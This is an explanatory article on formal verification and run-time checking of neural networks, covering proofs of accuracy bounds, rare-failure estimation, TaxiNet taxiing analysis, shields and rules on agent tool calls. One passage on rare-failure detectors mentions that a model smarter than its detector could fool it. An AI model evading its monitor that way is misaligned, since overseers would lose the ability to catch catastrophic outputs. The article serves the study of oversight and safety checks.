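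Each proof combines a program with a theorem. The program reads a model's weights and computes a number. The theorem, which Gross and colleagues proved on paper, guarantees that for any model with this architecture, the number is no higher than that model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The simplest program runs the model on every list. It finds the exact accuracy in about $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) operations. For lists of 20 numbers it would need about $2^{148}$ operations, $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

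### How understanding the weights shortens the proof

To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first reverse-engineered how the models do the task, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability. The models' single layer is an attention layer, which gives each number in the list a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, with each share proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. It then adds up contributions from the numbers, weighted by their shares. In the trained models, the score rises by about 1.24 when a number increases by 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times the share of a number that is 1 smaller. Each number's contribution mostly favours that number as the answer.

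In the list (10, 60, 20, 58), for example, 60 gets about 92 per cent of the attention, and the model answers 60. Lists with several copies of a number just below the largest are harder. In (60, 59, 59, 59), 60 gets only about 53 per cent of the attention.

A shorter proof checks only simplified lists. Each keeps the original list's largest number and its last number, which has its own effect on the output, and contains at most one other value. For the list (12, 60, 35, 20), the simplified lists combine 60 and 20 with 12s or with 35s, but never with both. Gross and colleagues proved that if the model is right on all the simplified versions of a list, it is right on the list itself. This works because the attention layer computes a weighted average, so the worst cases are at the extremes. There are about 87,000 ways to choose the largest, last and third numbers. Gross and colleagues call this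 the cubic proof because its length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

Still shorter proofs find the worst case for each part of the calculation separately and add the results, instead of going through all these combinations. As with interval bounds for image classifiers, this can weaken the bound considerably, because the separate worst cases may never occur together. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this weakening by moving the predictable variation of one part into the other before taking minimums. Without this step, the 70.2 per cent bound in the table falls to 34.9 per cent.

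| Proof | Operations | Average bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic: check simplified lists | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Find worst cases for the parts separately | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Also use simplified versions of two parts | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |

For comparison, a program that always answers 63 is right for 6.1 per cent of lists. The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every list, and its bound is less than 5 percentage points below the true accuracy. The gap arises because the proof counts a list as wrong whenever the model fails on a simplified version of it, even if the model answers the list itself correctly. The method also works on longer lists, and for 20 numbers it gives a proven average bound of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes.

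Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variations on the shortest kind. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Among proofs that relied on the same simplified account of the attention scores, the bounds tended to be tighter for models that fitted the account better. Even in the group where this relationship was clearest, fit accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds.

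This makes a proof useful for testing an explanation of a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a program that takes the weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed level of performance. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to networks that had learned operations from abstract algebra. The method gave bounds for a large fraction of the networks, and many of those without a bound turned out not to match the explanation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the proofs to ReLU layers, which the largest-number models don't have.

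### Small errors that a proof must add up

Gross and colleagues couldn't make their proofs much shorter because of small errors that follow no known pattern. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and the resulting table is very simple, with the pattern "larger numbers score higher" about 620 times as strong as the next. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would shorten the proof, but it leaves a small error in each matrix. Nobody knows how those errors combine, so the proof has to allow for the worst combination. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

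The gap between the worst-case and typical error grows quickly with the number of errors and steps. As a rough calculation, suppose a step adds up 32 errors of size 0.01. If their signs are random, the total is usually around $0.01 \times \sqrt{32} \approx 0.06$, but the worst case is 0.32, more than five times as large. With 10,000 errors per step, the worst case is 100 times the typical total. If that factor multiplies over ten steps, the bound is $10^{20}$ times too large.

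Better interpretability might not help. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If the errors cancel only because they are unrelated, there is no structure for a proof to use.

### The dispute over verifying weights

Quinn Dougherty, who promotes formal methods for AI security, considers this close to a negative result. Dougherty argues that this kind of proof would take far too many resources on anything like a current transformer, and that formal methods should be applied to the infrastructure an AI might attack and the interfaces through which it acts, not to the learned component at all.

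The compute formula on its own is weak evidence for Dougherty's conclusion. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the cube of the vocabulary size is about $10^{14}$, roughly the number of operations needed to run the toy model on every list. But the formula applies only to models with one attention layer that perform this one task. A language model has many layers, so its proof would need a new explanation and a new theorem, and the error bounds could grow at every layer. The possible growth in error supports the conclusion better than the amount of compute the toy proofs need.

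*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) makes two objections to verifying weights. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests Python programs on generated inputs, and values formal verification as one method among several. The first objection is that even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The largest networks in the solver competition are much smaller. An accuracy bound must also cover the whole input distribution, while local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one image.

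The other objection is that the largest-number proofs are about real numbers, while the model computes with rounded ones. Gross and colleagues left this gap to future work, but they describe a repair. If rounding changes the computed bound $b$ by at most $\varepsilon$ and the model's accuracy by at most $\varepsilon'$, then the deployed model's accuracy is at least $b - \varepsilon - \varepsilon'$. So for a small model, rounding weakens the result by an amount that someone could calculate, but doesn't make the proof irrelevant. In a deep network, worst-case rounding errors may build up just as the other errors do.

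Gross and colleagues accept that nobody knows whether their approach will scale. They think that proofs are difficult mostly because networks are difficult to understand, and that progress therefore depends on interpretability.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work on largest-number models, also considers proofs about large networks unworkable. It proposes estimating a network's behaviour from its weights instead. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the problem to the digits of $\pi$. Nearly everyone expects a tenth of them to be zeros, because nothing is known to favour one digit over another, but nobody has proved it. A heuristic explanation likewise assumes that the parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a connection, which changes the estimate. For the largest-number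 task, this method gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds. Unlike a bound, an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy.

The centre's main interest is in rare failures. Let $D$ be a distribution of inputs, $M$ a model, and $C$ a detector that returns 1 when an output is catastrophic. The quantity to estimate is

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big].$$

Ordinary testing can't measure the probability of failure if failures are rare enough. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If one can tell from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, the probability that the detector returns 1 is $10^{-18}$, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it. Direct testing would take about $10^{18}$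 samples. This estimate depends on independence, though. If the three conditions always occurred together, the probability would be $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested such estimates on transformers with one, two and four layers. In each case, the rare event was the model predicting a particular token when given random text of a specified kind, such as a string of hexadecimal characters. Wu and Hilton selected events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which they measured using about four billion samples. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the event, then corrected for the bias introduced by the search, did better than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity. Both kinds did better than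 plain sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that search methods often find no triggering input for the rarest events and return an estimate of zero. The strongest extrapolation method tends to overestimate the probability of these events. In a safety audit, an estimate of zero is more dangerous than an overestimate, so a method that overestimates can be the better choice.

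The centre's researchers have since turned to simpler networks with random weights, as the talk *Low probability estimation* describes. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calculating a network's average output without running it on any input. For example, suppose a neuron computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard Gaussians. The difference is Gaussian with variance 2, so the neuron's average output is $1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56$. The method calculates statistics like these for each layer from those of the previous layer, including measures of how far the values depart from a Gaussian distribution.

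On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions had about a tenth to a hundredth of the squared error of sampling for the same amount of computation. For rare events with probabilities near two in a million, the method kept its relative error below 30 per cent using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, while sampling with that much computation does worse than guessing that the probability is zero.

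Wu and colleagues proved that, for wide enough networks, their method needs less computation than sampling to reach a given small error. But the error in that theorem is an average over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee the estimate for any one network. Extending the method to trained networks, whose weights aren't random, is an open problem. The most detailed versions of the method also did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers.

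### Proofs about circuits

Other researchers keep proof but apply it to a smaller claim. A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly produces a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test such a claim by fixing the rest of the network at constant values and checking a sample of inputs to see whether the output stays nearly the same. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require this for every input in a region $Z$, such as the neighbourhoods of several images:

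$$\forall z \in Z.\ \ \|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta.$$

Here $f_G$ is the full network, $f_C$ is the circuit with everything else fixed, and $\delta$ is a tolerance. The full network is a reference implementation, so nobody has to define the task. To check the requirement, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network and give it to the solver $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN.

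Circuits that seemed right on samples often failed this check. Only 46.5 per cent passed for a classifier of small photographs, and 19.2 per cent for a digit classifier. Hadad and colleagues then built circuits by removing one component at a time, but only when the solver could prove that the requirement still held, so all of these circuits pass. For the photograph classifier, they averaged 19.2 components, compared with 16.5 for the circuits based on samples, and each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a quarter of a second.

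Hadad and colleagues also give conditions under which a circuit has no unnecessary parts. Testing the removal of one part at a time can miss unnecessary parts. For example, if a circuit takes the exclusive-or of the bits $a$, $b$ and $b$, the two copies of $b$ cancel and the output is $a$. Removing any single part changes the output, but removing both copies of $b$ doesn't.

These experiments used small image networks, and the solvers can't yet handle current language models. As with any reference implementation, the circuit must also reproduce the network's mistakes.

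### What there is to prove about open-ended text

Faster solvers and better explanations could make a proof easier to produce, but they wouldn't supply a specification. A bound on average performance needs a distribution of inputs and a formally defined score. For the largest-number task, the distribution is uniform over lists, and the score compares the model's output with the maximum. For a chatbot, someone would have to describe what people will type and give a formula that separates good replies from bad ones.

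Some narrow properties of text can be defined precisely. One is Wu and Hilton's rare event, in which the model predicts one particular token. Another is that a reply contains none of a set of forbidden words, but a short program can enforce that on each reply without a theorem about the weights. Neither property comes close to defining a helpful or harmless answer.

The detector $C$ is meant to fill this gap. The Alignment Research Center suggests building it from language models that investigate each output. The probability is then well defined, because $C$ is a fixed function, but it is the probability that the detector raises an alarm, not the probability of a catastrophe. The center acknowledges that a model smarter than its detector could find ways to fool it. Even a perfect proof about $C(M(x))$ would not solve that problem.

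In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an Alignment Research Center researcher writing in a personal capacity lists what the centre's plan for aligning AI still needs. One need is a mathematically defined function that scores how good a model's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, are. The function would not have to be fast or practical, but nobody has one, and the researcher considers this the most neglected part of the plan.

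## Aircraft taxiing by camera: deriving a requirement on the network from the whole system

People can often state exactly which outcomes are acceptable for a machine that moves, whereas nobody has a formula that scores a chatbot's replies. Boeing is developing an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its neural network, TaxiNet, takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and the angle between its heading and the centreline in degrees. A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft.

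A centreline, like a car, is hard to define in terms of pixels, and skid marks, poor light or bad weather can hide it. The requirement on the aircraft is simpler, because it only has to stay on the taxiway. Researchers have used this requirement to calculate how often errors by the network, TaxiNet, would take the aircraft off the taxiway, and to work out which errors are harmless.

### Requirements in temporal logic

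Temporal logic adds operators such as "at every moment" and "at some moment" to ordinary logic. Seshia and colleagues write the emergency brake's requirement, that a moving car stays more than $\Delta$ away from any object, as

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big[\text{moving} \Rightarrow \mathrm{dist}(x_{AV}, x_{env}) > \Delta\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", $x_{AV}$ is the car's position and $x_{env}$ is the position of an object near it. Suppose $\Delta$ is 5 metres and the car stops 6 metres from a wall. The formula still holds if a cyclist then rides up to within a metre of the stationary car, but it fails if the car rolls forward while the cyclist is there.

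For the aircraft, let $c$ be the true distance from the centreline and $h$ the true heading. The requirement is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big[\,|c| \le 8 \ \wedge\ |h| \le 35\,\big].$$

The aircraft is off the taxiway beyond 8 metres and is hard to manoeuvre back beyond 35 degrees. An engineer who expects occasional failures can ask for a probability instead. The query $P_{=?}[\mathbf{F}\,(|c| > 8)]$, where $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some moment", gives the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway.

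To check either formula, engineers need a model of the whole loop: the camera, the network, the controller and the aircraft's movement. They can model the controller and the movement with established techniques, but the camera and the network are difficult to model.

### Replacing the camera and network with a table of errors

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and network with a component that makes random errors at the rate TaxiNet makes them. They divided the taxiway into five positions and the headings into three: straight, left and right. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which the true position and heading were known, and counted its answers. Such a table of counts is a confusion matrix. For heading, it is:

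| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

If $C(s, e)$ is the number of images with true state $s$ and estimate $e$, the probability of that estimate is

$$\alpha(s, e) = \frac{C(s, e)}{\sum_{e'} C(s, e')}.$$

When the aircraft points straight, for example, the model's estimate is "straight" with probability $4748/7035 \approx 0.675$ and "left" with probability 0.304. A second matrix covers position, and the model assumes that heading and position errors are independent.

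Together with the controller and the movement rules, these probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. Each move has three steps:

1. The model draws an estimated position and heading, using the probabilities for the true ones.
2. The controller chooses a command from the estimates. If they are "centre" and "pointing left", it turns right.
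3. The movement rules give the next true state. An aircraft that was in the centre and pointing straight is now one position to the right, pointing right.

The model checker PRISM, a program that analyses such chains, adds up the probabilities of all paths that break the requirement. Short paths can be worked out by hand from the published matrices. An aircraft that starts in the centre, pointing straight, needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway. On the right-hand side, the path is:

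| Move | True state before the move | Command | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Centre, straight | Turn right | 0.266 |
| 2 | One position right, pointing right | Straight on | 0.199 |
| 3 | Two positions right, pointing right | Straight on | 0.172 |

The product is about 0.0091. The mirror-image path on the left has a probability of about 0.00006, so the aircraft leaves the taxiway within three moves about 0.91 per cent of the time, almost always on the right. The difference arises because TaxiNet, according to the matrix, recognises 96 per cent of left headings but only 52 per cent of right ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may be responsible for this imbalance, which would not be visible from TaxiNet's overall heading accuracy of 70 per cent.

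They also added a run-time guard, a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They used 5,554 other images to learn rules of the form "if these neurons have values in these ranges, the estimate is off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees". When an image matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system enters a fail-safe state.

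| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images accepted | 100% | 82.1% |
| Heading accuracy | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Position accuracy | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Leaves taxiway within three moves | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Turns beyond 35 degrees within three moves | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The last two rows again follow from the published matrices. Accuracy rises by only a few points, but the risk falls by more than half because the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after several bad commands in a row, and the guard makes each one less likely.

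### How far to trust the probability

The entries in the matrix are estimates from a finite sample. None of the 2,101 images of a left-pointing aircraft produced the estimate "right", so that error has a probability of zero in the model. If its true rate were one in a thousand, a sample of that size would contain no such error about 12 per cent of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but they had to leave out the errors they had never observed. The calculation also didn't finish within two hours when the horizon was longer than three moves. Without the intervals, PRISM took under a tenth of a second for a horizon about ten times as long.

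*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) starts by giving each probability in the perception model an interval, then computes the lowest and highest chances of safety that fit those intervals. For 95 per cent confidence in a model with 15 states, each state's interval must hold with a confidence of $1 - 0.05/15$, or about 99.7 per cent.

A larger sample reduces this uncertainty only if the images are like those the aircraft will encounter. The analysis assumes that the images are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which is the requirement of representative data that nobody can define. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25 per cent of images in a bright dataset and 53.87 per cent in a dark one, so a single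 matrix for both datasets would not describe either accurately.

Watson and colleagues build a separate matrix for each lighting condition. From each matrix they calculate, for every starting state, the probability of an error during a stretch of taxiway and the probability of each state the aircraft may end in. They multiply the resulting tables to get the risk for a bright stretch followed by a dark one. They also prove rules that bound the risk when the order of conditions is unknown. An expert still has to list the conditions and supply images of each, and the bound doesn't cover conditions missing from the list, such as snow.

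Another problem is that the model draws each move's error independently, whereas a shadow that misleads the network in one image will probably mislead it in the next. Suppose the controller gives a bad command 10 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability of three bad commands in a row is 0.1 per cent. If instead every command is bad on the one trip in ten that has bad light, the probability is 10 per cent. The same problem affects the guard. Ten independent rejections in a row have a probability of about three in 100 million, but fog that spoils one image is likely to spoil the next nine.

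In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu responds to doubts about the dataset by saying that this is an average-case analysis and that a system should be safe at least in the average case. That is a reasonable minimum, because a system that leaves the taxiway in nearly one of every hundred three-move runs on its developers' own images isn't ready for use, whatever the other images look like.

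### Removing the network and deriving an assumption

A worst-case guarantee can't depend on a sample of images. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues therefore removed the camera and network from the model and calculated what the rest of the system needs from them.

This is assume-guarantee reasoning, a way to verify a system one part at a time. Let $M_1$ be the controller and the aircraft, $M_2$ the camera and the network, $P$ the requirement, and $A$ an assumption about the estimates that $M_2$ produces. The rule is

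$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\, M_1\, \langle P\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_2\, \langle A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle P\rangle}.$$

If $M_1$ satisfies $P$ whenever $A$ holds, and $M_2$ always satisfies $A$, then the two parts together satisfy $P$. The weakest assumption is the $A$ that forbids exactly the sequences of estimates that lead to a violation of $P$. The algorithm computes it by letting the estimates take any value, finding every sequence that takes $M_1$ to an error, and removing those sequences.

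The researchers' smallest model has three positions, with boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the centreline, and three headings. That gives nine possible estimates, but the controller has only three commands:

| Command | Estimates that cause it |
|---|---|
| Turn right | left and straight; left and pointing left; centre and pointing left |
| Straight on | centre and straight; left and pointing right; right and pointing left |
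| Turn left | right and straight; right and pointing right; centre and pointing right |

An aircraft that points straight and turns right moves one position to the right and then points right. If it continues straight on, it moves another position to the right. If it turns left instead, it straightens up without changing position. With perfect estimates, the aircraft never breaks either limit. With wrong ones, starting in the centre and pointing straight, the outcome depends on the sequence:

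| Estimates, in order | Commands | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Centre, pointing left", then "centre, straight" | right, straight on | Off the taxiway |
| "Centre, pointing left", then correct estimates | right, left, left, right | Back in the centre, pointing straight |
| "Centre, pointing left", "right, straight", "left, straight" | right, left, right | Off the taxiway |
| "Left, pointing right" every time | straight on, always | Stays in the centre |

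Two consecutive wrong estimates can cause an accident on this taxiway, but a single one never does. In the last row of the table, both parts of every estimate are wrong, yet the aircraft stays exactly where it should.

The algorithm gives the acceptable estimates for each true state:

| True state | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Any | 9 of 9 |
| Centre, pointing left or right | Straight on, or turn back | 6 of 9 |
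| Left or right position, straight | Straight on, or turn inwards | 6 of 9 |
| Left or right position, pointing outwards | Turn inwards | 3 of 9 |

Each row is a requirement on the network. For example, if the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the centreline and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right, the network must output one of the three estimates that make the controller turn left. This requirement follows from the limits on the aircraft, the controller and the movement rules, so nobody had to write it or define a centreline in pixels. It also allows harmless errors, which an accuracy test would count as failures.

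The method worked on much finer grids. With 101 positions, the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states, but the assumption had only 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds.

### What the system can observe while taxiing

The requirements in the last table refer to the aircraft's true position and heading. During taxiing, the system can observe the network's estimates and the commands, but not the true state, which is why it needs the network. Engineers can test the requirements on labelled images, where the true state is known, but they can't check them with a solver such as Marabou, because nobody can write the true state as a formula over the pixels.

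*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit for perception contracts, a related method. A perception contract specifies how far the estimate may be from the true value in each state. Researchers fit the contract to data and then prove that the system is safe whenever it holds. In work on automated landing, they used contracts to find the ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which the landing was safe. The contract can't serve directly as an alarm during a landing, because checking it would also require the true position.

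Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also derived an assumption that refers only to the estimates. A run-time monitor can check it and stop the aircraft when the sequence of estimates becomes unsafe. Using PRISM, they confirmed that a monitored aircraft never breaks either limit in the model. In general, an assumption with fewer variables must forbid more, because it has to ensure safety for every true state that fits what the monitor has observed. Seshia and colleagues anticipated this trade-off in 2017. They wanted the weakest possible assumption, but accepted that it may have to be stronger for a system to be able to monitor it.

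The monitor can track the aircraft from the estimates alone, even though any of them could be wrong, because the model starts in a known state and contains no random movement. The estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine where the aircraft goes. In the three-position model, each of the monitor's seven states corresponds to exactly one true position and heading.

The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the starting state and the movement rules. If the aircraft might start at either edge, pointing outwards, no command is safe in both cases. If a gust of wind or a slippery patch shifts the aircraft, the monitor can no longer track it and the proof no longer applies. In this model, even a network that ignores its images and always outputs "centre, straight" satisfies the assumption, because nothing pushes the aircraft off its line. On a real taxiway, much of the camera's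 purpose is to correct for wind and uneven ground.

As the run gets longer, the probability that the monitor stops the aircraft approaches 1, though more slowly with a more accurate network. Given the published error rates, the monitor in the three-position model has a 7.7 per cent chance of stopping the aircraft by the second image.

These probabilities depend heavily on the choice of grid. Without the monitor, the aircraft in the three-position model has a 6.4 per cent chance of leaving the taxiway within two moves. In the five-position model, it can't leave within two moves and has a 0.91 per cent chance of leaving within three. Both models describe the same network and use the same 11,108 images, but each move covers a wider strip of taxiway on the coarser grid. The probabilities are useful for comparing designs on one grid, such as the system with and without its monitor, but they don't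 measure the risk to a real aircraft.

### Constraints that guide a search for failures

Researchers had already derived constraints on a network from a system-level requirement. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017) studies an emergency brake that uses radar for obstacles within 30 metres and a camera with an image classifier for those farther away. The method analyses the car twice, first with a classifier that is always right and then with one that is always wrong. The classifier matters only where the two analyses give different results.

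As a simplified example, suppose the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared as soon as either sensor detects a stationary obstacle. At 20 metres per second it needs 25 metres to stop, so the radar alone is enough and the classifier's errors are harmless. At 25 metres per second it needs 39 metres. If the obstacle first appears 60 metres away, the car stops in time only if the classifier detects it. If it first appears 35 metres away, the car hits it either way. A tool can then focus on situations like the one at 60 metres, looking for images that the classifier gets wrong and simulating whether the error causes a crash. According to Mitra and colleagues, this approach has found failures in driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters.

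Seshia and colleagues, whose team developed this method, describe such constraints as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network. The constraints identify speeds, distances and scenes in which an error could be dangerous, but they don't state which output is right for a given image. Requiring the classifier to be right in all those scenes would again need a definition of an obstacle, and it would be too strict because some errors there cause no crash.

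The weakest assumption states exactly which sequences of outputs are acceptable, so it is a specification in a way that these constraints are not. Păsăreanu and colleagues do not prove that the network satisfies it. They consider such a proof infeasible because the network is complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely, so they rely on the monitor instead.

### Replacing only the camera

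Recent work keeps the network in the model and replaces the camera with an image generator, another neural network that produces the image the camera would capture in a given state. A verifier can then analyse the complete loop. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a common test problem in which an emergency braking system must stop a car before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The state is the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle. The generator produces a new image every 0.05 seconds from the distance and four random numbers.

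Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled this problem for every starting state, whereas the best earlier verifier had left 38 per cent undecided. Their procedure divides the starting states into cells and simulates many runs from each cell to look for a crash. If it finds none, it tries to prove that no run from the cell can crash. A cell counts as settled if either step succeeds. On a version with colour images, which nobody had verified before, the procedure settled over 80 per cent.

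A proof about generated images applies to a real car only as far as those images match what the camera would record. In the older generator, the four random numbers have no direct physical meaning, and the test problem limits each to between $-0.01$ and 0.01, so nobody can say which weather or lighting the proof covers. Akinwande and colleagues trained a new generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. For both braking and aircraft taxiing, it reproduced unseen images more accurately than older generators with up to 130 times as many parameters. Akinwande and colleagues ran the verification only for braking. The images came from a simulator, so the comparison doesn't show how well the generator matches a real camera.

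*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this gap by checking the guarantee after the proof, using data from the place where the system will operate. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) instead allows for errors in the estimate. In a simulated taxiing task with 15 states, it replaces the network's single estimate with a set of possible states and combines this with a shield, a component that overrides unsafe actions.

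## Run-time checks on actions and on generated code

The monitor can stop the taxiing aircraft even though nobody has specified what the camera network should output for a given image. Engineers can likewise treat any model's output as a proposal and check it before it takes effect. They then need to specify acceptable outputs rather than the model itself. They can usually specify only some of what must not happen for physical actions and payments, but for generated code they can sometimes specify the whole task.

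### A shield for a water tank

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It tries bad actions as it learns, so a safety rule has to hold both during and after training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues enforce such rules with a shield, a component that lets the learner take only safe actions. They compute the shield from a safety rule in temporal logic and a rough model of the environment, which lists what could happen after each action. The model doesn't need probabilities or rewards.

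One of their examples is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out every second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. If $\ell$ is the level and $\mathbf{X}$ means "one second later", the rule is

$$\begin{aligned}&\mathbf{G}\,[\,0 < \ell < 100\,]\\ \wedge\ &\mathbf{G}\,[\,(\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{closed}) \Rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{closed} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{closed})\,]\\ \wedge\ &\mathbf{G}\,[\,(\text{closed} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{open}) \Rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{open})\,].\end{aligned}$$

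A program solves this as a game in which the controller sets the valve and the environment chooses any flows that the model allows. The program marks every state that breaks the rule as lost, then also marks any state where every available action could lead to a lost state. It repeats the second step until no new states are marked. An action is safe if it leads to an unmarked state for all flows that the model allows.

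With levels in whole litres, the upper limit is easy to work out by hand. An open valve can add 2 litres a second, and the level must not exceed 99:

1. If the valve must stay open for one more second, the level can be at most 97.
2. If it must stay open for two more seconds, the level can be at most 95.
3. Opening the valve commits it to three seconds, so the level can be at most 93.

The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, a level that leaves room for more than 6. A check that looked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at 97 litres. A second later the tank could hold 99 litres, and the valve would have to stay open for two more seconds. The controller would then have to risk an overflow or break the valve rule. The same reasoning gives a lower limit. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which 3 litres can drain,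 so the shield allows closing only at 4 litres or more.

Alshiekh and colleagues report these two limits, and the rest of the table follows from the same arithmetic. It applies when the valve has kept its setting long enough to change:

| Level in litres | Safe if the valve is closed | Safe if the valve is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open it | Leave it open |
| 2–3 | Either | Leave it open |
| 4–93 | Either | Either |
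| 94–97 | Leave it closed | Either |
| 98–99 | Leave it closed | Close it |

The rule doesn't mention the tank's heater, whose energy use depends on the water level in a way nobody has described. The learner must find an energy-efficient schedule, and the shield leaves it free to do so over most of the range. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then force a violation.

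### What the shield experiments showed

A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it. A learner whose actions get replaced may never learn to avoid the unsafe ones, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on simulated tasks:

| Task | Safety rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
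| Robot in two grid worlds | Don't hit walls or the other robot; leave a bomb within two steps | Only unshielded robots received negative rewards |
| Car driving round a block | Don't hit a wall | Never crashed with a shield; still crashed at the end of training without one |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine video game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without any divers | Same performance as without a shield, and no violations |
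| Water tank | The rule above | Best schedule found with or without a shield, but sooner with one |

Computing each shield for the robots, the car and the tank took two seconds or less. The results show that safety does not have to slow learning, but the experiments used small simulated worlds with rules that were easy to model.

In *Seaquest*, the learner received only the screen image, while the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine has gauges for depth and oxygen, but a car has no comparable instrument for detecting pedestrians. Its shield would have to rely on a neural network that processes camera images, like the one whose mistakes it is meant to catch.

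The guarantee also depends on the model of the environment. If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 5 litres a second, the levels no longer fit the model. Any such state counts as a win for the controller in the game, so the shield no longer has to block anything. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the method's main downside but argue that it is unavoidable because the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

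### Rules on an agent's tool calls

A language-model agent acts through tools, which are functions that, for example, read an inbox, send a payment or cancel a booking. A program can inspect the name and arguments of each tool call before it runs, even though nobody has a model of an office as complete as the model of the tank.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for such rules. Each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the program asks the user to confirm. In tests, the rules stopped over 90 per cent of unsafe code executions and all the hazardous actions of simulated household robots, and added milliseconds of delay. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the robot rules instead, 96 per cent of the alarms were correct, but the rules missed 29 per cent of the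 hazards.

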